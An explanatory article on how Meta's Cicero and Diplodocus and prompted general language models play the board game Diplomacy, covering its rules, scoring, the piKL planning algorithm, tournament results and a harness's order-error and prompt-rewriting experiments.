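# Prompted language models and Cicero as players of Diplomacy

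## The game of Diplomacy and the two kinds of AI player

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959, and people have since played it in person, by post, by e-mail and on websites. It has no dice. Players spend much of their time privately making plans and deals, which the rules don't require them to keep, and then they all move at the same time.

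That mix of tactics and negotiation made the game a long-standing problem for AI research. In 2022 a team at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays only Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. By 2025 general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, could also play complete games from a written description of the board, without training specific to Diplomacy. Both kinds of player face the same problems, which come from the game's rules.

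### The rules

Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players assign the powers at random, which is the only element of chance in the game according to the current rulebook (Renegade Game Studios, 2023). The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are *supply centres*. A player may have as many units (armies and fleets) as supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve without an owner. Players usually take those within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player. Anyone who gets to 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright.

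Play begins in 1901, and each year has a spring turn and a fall turn. On each turn the players negotiate, secretly write one *order* for each of their units, then reveal all the orders together. The four orders are to hold in place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army from one coast to another. After the fall turn, each supply centre passes to whoever has a unit in it, and the players add or remove units to match the number of centres they now control.

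All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a region at a time. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same region, neither gets in, which players call a standoff. A single unit can't push out a single defender either. To advance against opposition, a player needs a *support order*, which adds one unit's strength to another unit's move or hold. The supporting unit stays where it is that turn. The greater strength wins, so 2 beats 1 and 3 beats 2. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, which makes this a game about negotiation.

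### What a promise of support is worth

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero with a message in which Austria asks Italy for support into Bohemia. Austria has an army in Vienna and Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both regions border Bohemia. Suppose a German army is holding in Bohemia.

If Austria attacks Bohemia from Vienna alone, its strength of 1 only equals that of the German army there, and neither army moves. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the attack, the strength rises to 2 and the German army must retreat. Without Italy, Austria would need a second army of its own next to Bohemia, which it can seldom spare because it starts with three units and has borders on several sides. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) makes the general point that players often cannot make effective progress alone and have to negotiate.

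Suppose Italy promises the support and then orders its army to hold. Austria's attack fails, and Austria has wasted a turn. Italy can do more harm if Bohemia is empty and Austria wants support in case a German army tries to enter at the same time. If Germany stays away, the Austrian army moves into Bohemia and leaves Vienna undefended, and the Italian army, one step away, can move into Vienna instead of giving the promised support. If that happens on a fall turn, Austria loses a supply centre and with it a unit.

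Austria can't protect itself by being vague, because a support order has to name the exact move it supports. Support for a move from Munich to Silesia does nothing for an army that goes from Munich to Tyrolia. So to get help, a player must say exactly where a unit is going, and a traitor could use that information.

A lie can stop another player's units without any attack. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia is about to leave. Germany orders its army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. The Russian army stays put, so the German army can't enter Prussia, and the fleet can't enter Berlin because the army is still there.

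Support can also fail when everyone has been honest. A support order is cancelled if the supporting unit is attacked from any region other than the one the support is aimed at. In the Bohemian example, a second German army moving from Munich against Tyrolia would cancel Italy's support, whether or not that attack succeeded. Austria would be stuck just as before, though Italy had kept its word. All orders are made public, so Austria can tell whether Italy broke its promise or had its support cancelled. Measuring honesty in this game therefore requires looking at what a player ordered as well as what happened on the board.

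Players keep promises partly because the game lasts many turns and the others remember. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) point out that nobody starts with the power to eliminate another player, and that a consistent liar eventually runs out of willing allies. But only one player can reach 18 centres, and that player will normally have to take some of them from former allies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which compares how people and language models negotiate, describes the game as zero-sum but dependent on coalitions. A good player therefore needs to judge when an alliance is about to stop serving its ally's interests or its own.

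### Full-press and no-press

The game described so far is *full-press* Diplomacy, where players negotiate privately in free text or speech. They may discuss anything, including orders for this turn, a truce for next year, or rumours about a third player. In *no-press* Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players send no messages and only submit orders.

Players can still cooperate in no-press games. Support orders work as before, and a player can support a neighbour's unit without asking. But, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, players have to infer one another's intentions from moves on the board. They see an army leaving a shared border as a friendly gesture and an army entering a neighbour's home territory as an act of war.

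No-press Diplomacy is useful for AI research because it removes language and leaves tactics and the prediction of other players. Neural networks first made progress in this variant. Researchers trained one on the moves of about 150,000 human games, and according to Meta's supplement, it was a massive improvement on the best hand-written program. Meta later built Diplodocus for no-press play and introduced it in the same year as Cicero. Results in one variant don't automatically carry over to the other, since a program can be excellent at no-press tactics and still be unable to negotiate.

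### Keeping score

A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright, but far more often nobody does. The official rules then allow the survivors to agree on an equal draw, or the group can set an end date beforehand and give the win to whoever has the most centres. Neither gives researchers much to measure, because an equal draw treats a survivor with two centres like one with fifteen, and a win or loss doesn't distinguish among the other six players.

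Cicero's games used a finer measure. By rule they stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years and sixteen rounds of movement, and the *sum-of-squares score* divided the points. Each player's share is its supply-centre count squared, divided by the total of all seven players' squared counts:

score of player *i* = *c*ᵢ² / (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*₇²)

Here is a finished game in which the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres.

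| Centres | Squared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42.0% |
| 8 | 64 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 36 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total: 34 | 238 | 100% |

The leader holds 29% of the centres and gets 42% of the points. Seven equal players would each get 14.3%, which is the baseline for any reported score. Cicero averaged 25.8% in its league against human opponents.

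Squaring makes an extra centre worth more to a large power than to a small one. If the leader in the table takes one centre from the player in second place, the leader's score rises from 42.0% to 49.6%. If the player with two centres takes one from the player with three, the gain is about two points. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a forum thread on webDiplomacy, the site where Cicero played, a player new to this scoring complained that it gave the smallest powers almost no reason to fight for survival and strong ones a huge incentive to fight over centres of no strategic value. The score also jumps at the 18th centre. A player with 17 centres facing rivals on 9, 5 and 3 scores 71.5%, and one more centre raises that to 100%.

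Sum-of-squares scoring remained in use after Cicero. *DipLLM* (2025), which tests a language model with extra training for the game, reports sum-of-squares scores for no-press matches in which one agent plays a single power and copies of its opponent play the other six. Here too, an agent exactly as good as its opponent should average about 14.3%.

### The two kinds of player

Cicero has two main parts, a dialogue model that writes messages and a planner that chooses moves. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Meta's team took a model already trained on internet text and *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on data from a particular task, in this case 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on webDiplomacy. The planner predicts what every player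 will do and picks a strong reply, using what it learned from human games and from games against itself. Before Cicero writes to another player, the planner also chooses moves for both of them, and the dialogue model generates a message to fit. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives an example in which Cicero plays France. If the plan has England supporting France into Burgundy, the model might politely ask England for that support. Filters then remove candidate messages that are nonsensical, don't fit the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

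A *prompted model* is a general language model that plays from instructions and a text description of the game, with no training on Diplomacy. It plays through a *harness*, software that describes the board to the model, collects its messages and orders, and passes them to the game engine. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that works with almost any model. On each turn, the harness sends each model a written description of the position, including that model's legal moves. The models exchange private or public messages for a few rounds, then return their orders. If a model answers too late or returns something unusable, the harness tries again, and if that fails, it orders the unit to hold. Even a model with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware, finished games without fine-tuning, at about a dollar a game.

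### Which trained parts are dispensable?

Cicero needed training for each of its jobs. It learned to write like a Diplomacy player and to predict moves from 125,261 human games on webDiplomacy, including the 40,408 mentioned above that contained messages. It learned which positions are good by playing against itself, and several of its filters are also trained classifiers. A prompted model has to do all of these jobs with one general network and whatever the harness supplies, which raises the question of which of Cicero's trained parts a general model can do without.

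Duffy and colleagues read the ability of small models to complete games as a sign that strategic reasoning comes naturally with large-scale language modelling and needs no specialised training. But completing a game takes little skill, since a power whose units only hold can also last for years if its neighbours are busy elsewhere. Playing well is a harder test, and on that the records of the two kinds of player are difficult to compare. Cicero played people, under sum-of-squares scoring, in games that stopped after 1908. In Duffy and colleagues' main benchmark, the tested model always played France against six copies of one small language model, in games that could run to 1925. Their score is the sum of the year a player survives to, its number of centres and a bonus for winning early. Survival alone therefore earns a good deal, whereas under sum-of-squares a survivor with one centre earns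 almost nothing.

The harness also complicates the question. Duffy and colleagues' version finds the enemy units and unclaimed supply centres nearest to each of the player's units and includes them in the description. Cicero's planner got its tactical judgement from training, while a prompted model may get part of its judgement from the programmer who chose what to include in the description. When a prompted model does well without one of Cicero's trained parts, it may have learned that skill from general text, or the harness may be supplying it.

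## How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero's planner starts with an *anchor policy*, a network trained on human games, which proposes plausible orders for every power. A second trained network, the *value function*, estimates how well each player would do if a given combination of those orders were played. An algorithm called *piKL* uses both networks to predict each player's likely orders, and it revises these predictions over many rounds because each player's best move depends on everyone else's. Cicero then picks the orders that score best against the predictions. It reruns the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits the latest result.

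### From 10²⁰ possible moves to 35

A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so even a power with three units can choose among more than 17,000 combinations. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger powers often have more than 10²⁰. An *action* is one such combination, with an order for each of a power's units, and a *policy* gives each action a probability.

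The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how the planner shortlists actions for each power. The planner first draws 30 actions from the anchor policy, which predicts what people would do from the board, the recent orders and the messages Cicero has seen. Because people overlook good moves, a faster network, which was trained through self-play and doesn't use messages, generates up to 1,024 more. The planner adds the 30 that this network gives the highest probability, then keeps the 35 candidates with the highest probability under the anchor policy. The shortlist can therefore include a strong but unusual move, but only if people might plausibly play it.

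Seven powers with 35 actions each still allow about 64 billion combinations, so the planner samples them. For each sample, it applies the rules of the game to get the next position, and the value function estimates every player's final score from there. These are sum-of-squares scores, so an estimate of 0.20 means a fifth of the points. Cicero looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value function to account for the rest of the game.

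The value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* acknowledges that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect a relationship over the rest of a game. If a betrayal would lose Cicero an ally's goodwill for years, the planner accounts for that loss only as far as the value function has learned to predict it from similar positions.

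### Why self-play alone is not enough

Programs for chess, Go and poker became superhuman largely by playing against themselves. In theory, with enough computing power, suitable self-play methods can solve any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They find a strategy that won't lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee fails in games where players need each other's help, because there can be several good ways to cooperate, and each works only if everyone involved uses it.

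In the earlier example of the attack on the German army in Bohemia, Austria can attack with Italian support, or Italy can attack with Austrian support, and either plan succeeds. But if each player expects the other to attack, both order support and nobody attacks. If each expects to lead the attack, both attack without support and fail. A program that has only played copies of itself will have settled on one plan, and nothing in its training would show it if people preferred the other.

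Bakhtin and colleagues found strong signs of this problem with DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. In the seven-player no-press game, DORA was very strong among players who shared its habits but mediocre among others. One DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%, while one SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

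The researchers also trained DORA twice from different random starting points. One run scored 7.5% when it played alone against six copies of the other, and the other run scored 3.2% in the reverse match. A difference in skill can't easily explain both low scores. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run reached its own equilibrium, a set of strategies that work well against each other but poorly against other strategies.

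Starting self-play from a network that already imitates people helps with this, but the program still drifts away from human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how often programs' most likely move matched the one a person had made. The match got worse as unrestrained self-play went on, even for a program that had started from human play. That program averaged 15% in a mixed pool of other agents, hardly better than an equal share. It seems that the pull towards human play has to last throughout training and through the planning in each game.

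### The penalty for straying from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to supply that pull. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm assumes that each player *i* tries to get a high score while also playing roughly as people do. In the version Cicero uses, each player maximises

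U*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) = u*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ · D_KL(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*)

Here π*ᵢ* is the player's own policy, π₋*ᵢ* is the other players' policies, u*ᵢ* is the player's expected score, which comes from the value function, and τ*ᵢ* is the anchor policy. The divergence D_KL is the sum, over all actions *a*, of π(*a*) · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often chooses actions that people almost never play. The *anchor strength* λ is the number of points subtracted from the expected score for each unit of divergence.

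If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

Q(*a*) is the player's expected score from action *a*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every action and divides each result by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1.

The formula holds because, at the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise U. Up to a constant, adding probability to action *a* changes U at the rate Q(*a*) − λ · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), so this quantity has to be the same for every action. Solving for π(*a*) gives the formula. If one action's expected score is λ higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are *e* (about 2.7) times the odds under the anchor policy.

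Suppose a player has agreed to leave a neighbour alone and must now choose between keeping the agreement and attacking. In this invented example, the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to keeping the agreement and 0.2 to attacking. The value function predicts a score of 0.20 for keeping it and 0.30 for attacking.

| λ | Weight for keeping: 0.8 · exp(0.20/λ) | Weight for attacking: 0.2 · exp(0.30/λ) | Probability of attack |
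|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.270 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 5.91 | 4.02 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹² | 99.98% |

At λ = 1 the prediction stays close to human habit, and at λ = 0.01 habit has little effect. The middle row, λ = 0.1, shows the trade-off. A player who followed the anchor policy would expect 0.22 with no penalty. One who always attacked would expect 0.30 but incur a penalty of 0.16, leaving 0.14. Attacking 40% of the time gives an expected value of 0.240 and a penalty of 0.011, leaving 0.229, the highest of any mixture.

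### How the predictions settle

The example kept the neighbour's behaviour fixed, but the neighbour also chooses its moves. Suppose the attack is worth 0.30 if the neighbour leaves its supply centre open and 0.10 if the neighbour guards it. When an attack becomes more likely, guarding becomes more valuable, so piKL raises the neighbour's probability of guarding in the next round. If that probability reaches one half, the attack is worth 0.20 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. The formula then gives the attack a 20% probability, the same as the anchor policy does.

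piKL goes through many such rounds. In round *t*, it takes each action's average score against the play of the earlier rounds, applies the formula, and blends the result into the running policy with a weight of 1/*t*. Later rounds therefore change the policy less and less, which stops it from swinging back and forth. Cicero runs 256 rounds for each opponent. In each calculation only Cicero and that opponent adjust their policies, and the fast network fills in orders for the other five. The planner works in pairs because conversations are private, and what two players have said to each other shapes only their expectations of each other.

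In the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a player who follows a generalised form of this procedure has vanishing average *regret*. Regret is how much better the player would have done, under the modified objective, by always using the best single policy. In a two-player game with opposed interests, the policies also converge to a unique equilibrium. Diplomacy has seven players, so that stronger result doesn't apply, and only experiments can show whether the predictions resemble real opponents.

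Cicero first predicts each opponent's actions separately. Because two opponents may be working together, it then draws 1,000 combinations of the opponents' actions and gives more weight to those in which the actions fit together, according to the network trained through self-play. Finally, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of u(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*), where λ = 0.003.

With such a small λ, Cicero is much freer to depart from the anchor policy than it assumes most other players are. In the invented case, the anchor policy prefers keeping the agreement by four to one, but at λ = 0.003 that preference is worth only about 0.004, or less than half a percentage point of score, so Cicero would attack. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the term makes Cicero choose the action most consistent with its conversations when several actions have similar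 values.

### A range of opponents

Using a single λ for all opponents assumes that everyone departs from human habit to the same degree. *Distributional lambda piKL*, or DiL-piKL, replaces it with a probability distribution over several values, and each player draws a new value in every round. Each value can be read as a type of player, where those with a high λ do what people usually do in a position and those with a low λ go for the best score they can find. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same method to model partners of different skill in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

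Cicero uses six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, equally likely and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the value of the attack in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the predicted chance that the player keeps the agreement falls to about 0.02% with a single λ of 0.03. With Cicero's six values it is about 12%, because a player with λ = 0.3 would still keep the agreement more often than not. People do pass up large gains, out of loyalty or because they haven't seen them, and a plan that ignored this possibility could go badly wrong.

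Cicero's planner also adjusts these values to the situation. It multiplies them by ten on the first turn, so that the range of openings it expects and plays is closer to what people play. It also raises them when the likely outcomes of a position vary widely, because informal observation suggests that people then react less to a given difference in value.

When the planner predicts moves, it varies Cicero's own λ too, because the opponents don't know what type of player they face. It uses the low fixed value only for Cicero's final choice. This method is a compromise between copying human play and computing the best reply to a model that copies it. Imitation models blunder more than people do, so a program trained only to beat them may learn to rely on blunders that people don't make.

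### Learning what a position is worth

Cicero's choice of moves depends on its value function. Meta had only about 100,000 final results from human games, and a game's result is weak evidence of how good any one position in the middle of it was. For example, two players with identical positions in 1903 can easily finish with 2 and 12 centres. Self-play can supply far more positions, as long as its players still behave somewhat like people.

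Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent, trains by playing games against itself and running DiL-piKL on every turn. It then adjusts its value function towards the average value of the positions that the resulting policies lead to. If Austria's position has an estimate of 0.15, and those policies lead to a position worth 0.20 with a probability of 60% and one worth 0.10 otherwise, the target is 0.16, and training moves the estimate a little towards it. A second network learns to imitate the policies that DiL-piKL computes, so it can propose better moves in later games. The anchor policy stays fixed throughout, which limits how far the players can drift from human conventions.

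Cicero needed a change to this method because allies in full-press games coordinate by talking. Simulating conversations in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so Meta's researchers used human orders, which show the results of conversations. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and an observer can't tell which. If a model predicts the two players' orders separately and gives each region a 50% chance, the support will match the attack only half the time. A model that predicts both players' orders together can learn that they almost always match. Meta trained a joint model on human games and used it as the anchor policy for Cicero's self-play, with λ fixed at 0.03.

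In tests between programs, the resulting value function did significantly better than one trained by the Diplodocus method when the opponents coordinated their moves. It did worse against opponents that chose their moves independently, which is expected if it had learned to rely on coordination.

Meta also measured how much self-play contributed to Cicero as a whole. In 280 full-press games, one Cicero playing against six programs that only imitated human play had an average score of 32.0%. With a value function trained only on human games in place of the self-play networks, the average fell to 25.8% (by coincidence, also Cicero's average in its league against people). Planning with human data alone therefore scored far above an equal share of one-seventh, or about 14%, and self-play added about six points.

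These figures need some caution because the imitation programs were easy to exploit. They had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they treated anyone who wrote often as a friend. The supplement reports that an agent's results against them rose almost in step with the number of messages it sent.

### Diplodocus against people

In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which. The organisers paid participants by the hour, which removed a reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes, and each game ended at a randomly chosen point from the game year 1909 onwards.

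Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus. During self-play, Diplodocus-Low had faced a mixture of players with λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, and Diplodocus-High a mixture with λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Both used λ = 0.0001 for their choices after the first turn, so the anchor policy did little more than break ties. The other two were DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best reply to a model that imitates people.

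| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-rated human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games. Elo ratings also account for the strength of the opponents and the powers a player was given. Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages, but one played two games and the other only one.

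The margins after the scores are standard errors, and they are large. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The researchers say the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

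Other evidence supports the gap with BRBot. In a pool of programs, where the margins of error were much smaller, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. DORA's result against people also agrees with the earlier experiments. It played at about the level of an average participant, although it had beaten top players in the two-player game.

Three expert players then reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", and another called it "very weak" because it abandoned its own position for questionable moves elsewhere. The first reviewer found it very good at recovering from losing positions but too aggressive for tournament play. The same reviewer wrote that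 BRBot signalled friendship to every other power at once, which made the signals meaningless.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls the same habits with more approval in *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026. Players traditionally treat Germany as an army power, but Diplodocus built fleets with it early and went for Scandinavia. Fleets can't move inland, so Germany's western border was weak and the plan depended on France not attacking. According to Zijlstra, most French players didn't attack because a Germany with fleets didn't look threatening. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

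Zijlstra also describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which is normally a hostile act, but then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although the support had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The anchor policy based on human play had evidently not made the program cautious or loyal, and there was little reason to expect it to with λ at 0.0001 for the program's own moves.

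These are one person's memories of games he found striking, and he helped to build the sister program, so they are weak evidence of how often Diplodocus played like this. They do fit how it chooses moves, because its planner maximises the average score and will choose a plan that sometimes ends in disaster if the good outcomes make up for it. Zijlstra says that experienced players learn to hold back until they can see who is friendly, which gives more consistent results. When under attack, he now fights for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia, even if that means losing home centres. He still doesn't play the full German opening, though he suspects that it would improve his average.

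## How prompted models read the board and write orders

Cicero's planner considers only valid orders, but a prompted model writes its own, so it can send a fleet inland or support an attack that nobody makes. The harness by Duffy and colleagues is the best-documented attempt to get usable orders from prompted models. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published their peer-reviewed paper in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025.

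### From board to text

The harness is built around a game engine, a program that stores the position and applies the rules. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, writes that the developers first gave the models everything the engine held, as lists of every territory, unit and possible move that grew longer each turn. With an average of 26 valid orders per unit, a full list of orders has about 80 entries for three units and more than 300 for twelve. Games froze in the middle of a move, and the models took seemingly random actions, many of which broke the rules. Sam Paech, one of the developers, then asked whether a person could play from that text. A person clearly could not, so the team replaced the lists with plain summaries of who controlled what, which regions connected and which moves mattered at that moment.

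In the finished harness, each model gets the current turn, the year in which the game will end, the location of every unit and the owner of every supply centre. It also gets the orders that all the powers gave in earlier turns and how those turned out, along with its own goals, diary and relationship ratings and the latest messages. A block of text on each region the model holds adds the tactical detail. The appendix of the paper includes one for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, which in paraphrase reads:

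> Sevastopol: a coastal region with a supply centre, held by Russia (you). Your fleet is here.
>
> Neighbours: Armenia, the Black Sea, Rumania.
>
> Nearest units that aren't yours: a Turkish fleet in Ankara (through Armenia), a Turkish army in Constantinople (through the Black Sea), a Turkish army in Smyrna (through the Black Sea and Constantinople).
>
> Nearest supply centres you don't control: Ankara (Turkey), Bulgaria (nobody), Constantinople (Turkey).
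>
> Possible orders: move to Armenia, which is empty (the units in Ankara and Smyrna could support this); move to Rumania, which is empty (the army in Budapest could support this); move to the Black Sea (the fleet in Ankara could support this); hold (the army in Moscow could support this).

To write this text, the harness finds the shortest route to each target, using one map for armies and another for fleets. A human player does this by eye. The text also lists the units that could support each move, so the model can see whom to write to. If Russia wants support into Rumania, for example, it should ask whoever owns the army in Budapest. But the text doesn't rate the moves, so the model has no equivalent of Cicero's value function.

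The summaries can also be wrong. The paper's other example, for an Italian army in Venice, lists Tyrolia among the nearest unclaimed supply centres, though it isn't a supply centre. It also routes the army to Vienna through Tyrolia and then Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. These errors may be in the illustration and not in the software, but a model that relied on such text could order the army to Tyrolia to capture a centre that doesn't exist.

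### From text to orders

In the benchmark, the models negotiate for three rounds before they write orders. In the public version, run with Duffy's employer, the newsletter company Every, each model can send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Each model then records its agreements and plans, and the harness prompts it for orders.

The order prompt sets the goal of 18 centres and adds some rules of play. To take a region, the model should order exactly one unit to move there and others to support it. An order for a fleet in a region with two coasts, such as Spain, must name the coast. Every unit should get an order, and holds "tend to be wasted". The prompt also warns that the list of possible orders leaves out support for another power's units, which the model has to work out by checking which foreign units are next to its own.

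That gap affects the cooperative part of the game most. To support an ally as promised, a player must write an order that the harness doesn't list, in the right notation. So when a prompted model doesn't deliver promised support, the cause may be a badly written order rather than a change of plan.

The model writes its reasoning in prose and then lists its orders in JSON, a text format that software can read. The orders use the game's shorthand. "F SEV - RUM" means that the fleet in Sevastopol moves to Rumania, and "A UKR S F SEV - RUM" means that the army in Ukraine supports that move. This arrangement fits two lessons Duffy lists from the project: step-by-step reasoning greatly reduces hallucinations, and structured output hampers a model's performance.

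The model has 30 seconds to answer. If its reply is late, unreadable or contains an invalid order, the harness retries and then, if necessary, falls back to a hold. The engine then resolves the orders of all seven powers together and adds the results to the history for the next turn.

The default hold lets a game continue after almost any mistake, but a unit whose order was unreadable then looks the same on the board as one whose player chose to hold. Some of the holds in the statistics may therefore be defaults applied by the harness, though probably a minority, since many models hold with more than half their units and invalid orders are much rarer.

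### How orders go wrong

Suppose Russia has a fleet in Sevastopol and armies in Ukraine and Moscow, and wants to take Rumania, which is empty. Its orders can fail in several ways.

| Problem | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid order | The army in Moscow supports the fleet's move to Rumania, which Moscow doesn't border | The engine rejects the order |
| Void support | The army in Ukraine supports the fleet's move to Rumania, but the fleet goes to the Black Sea | The engine accepts the order, which has no effect |
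| Blocked move | The fleet moves to Rumania without support, and so does a Turkish army | Neither unit gets in |
| Needless hold | All three units hold | Rumania stays open to someone else |

Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, depending on the model. Duffy and colleagues call these rates quite high but expected, since they were testing general chat models without training on Diplomacy. Invalid orders are a bigger problem for attacks on defended regions, which need at least two valid orders, a move and a support. If errors are independent, both orders are valid 88% of the time at an error rate of 6%, and 74% at 14%.

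Models sometimes give invalid orders in Diplomacy even when they have been given the legal ones, and they make the same mistake in chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess by calling commands, found that models sometimes choose an illegal move even after requesting and receiving the list of legal moves. However, 62% of the errors in that benchmark were responses that the software couldn't interpret, and 38% were illegal moves. Some games ended abnormally for 54 of the 76 models analyzed. A Diplomacy harness that replaces both unreadable answers and illegal orders with a hold therefore probably measures how well a model formats its answers as well as how well it understands the rules.

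The engine rejects an invalid order, so the model gets a chance to correct it. It accepts a void support, because supporting a move that the other unit doesn't make is still legal. About half of the orders to support a move succeeded in Duffy and colleagues' games. Some of the others were void, and some failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit or drove it out. A void support isn't always the fault of the player who ordered it, because an ally may ask for help with one move and then make another. But if both units belong to the same player, the model has written two conflicting orders in the same list.

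Holding too often was the most common weakness. Many models, especially small ones, held with more than half their units, and only the large ones, such as Grok 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, regularly gave support and convoy orders. Holding is rarely a unit's best option even in defence, because a supporting unit defends its own region just as strongly while also helping a neighbour. If two adjacent armies are holding, for example, having one support the other instead would make the supported army twice as hard to dislodge.

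The paper's success rates don't measure skill directly because they combine different kinds of failure. A move that ends in a standoff may have been a mistake, or the player may have wanted to keep an enemy out of the region. Still, stronger models succeeded more often with both moves and supports.

### Errors in larger positions

For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn went up with the number of units. Some of that increase comes from having more orders to write. A model that gets one order in ten wrong will average 0.3 invalid orders per turn with three units and 1.2 with twelve. But Duffy and colleagues also found that orders succeed less often as the prompt gets longer, and the prompt grows with every unit. A winning model therefore has to find its orders in more text while coordinating more units.

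The exceptions were o3 and o3-pro, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025. Their invalid orders hardly increased as they gained units, so the share of their orders that were invalid fell. Duffy and colleagues don't explain the difference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so o3 may have checked its orders against the list, but the experiments didn't test this.

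### Rewriting the prompt to reduce holding

Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to make the models more active. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, gave hold orders less often after each rewrite.

| Prompt | Main addition | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of priority: support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
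| Version 2 | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Absolute language, a required count of centres to capture, more examples of support | 24.1% |

The third version included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". With this version, moves rose to 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. Supports and convoys together made up about 10%, so at most around one move in seven could have had its own supporting unit. Mistral-Small had become much more active, but it still attacked mostly with single units, which can't dislodge another unit without support.

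The share of moves that succeeded rose with each version for all the models, so the extra moves weren't simply reckless. Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders also rose by 18% with the third version. The clearest effect was on the results of Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. Playing France, it won three games in ten with the baseline prompts and nine in ten with the third version, and it captured nearly twice as many supply centres. Ten games is a small sample, but by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifty.

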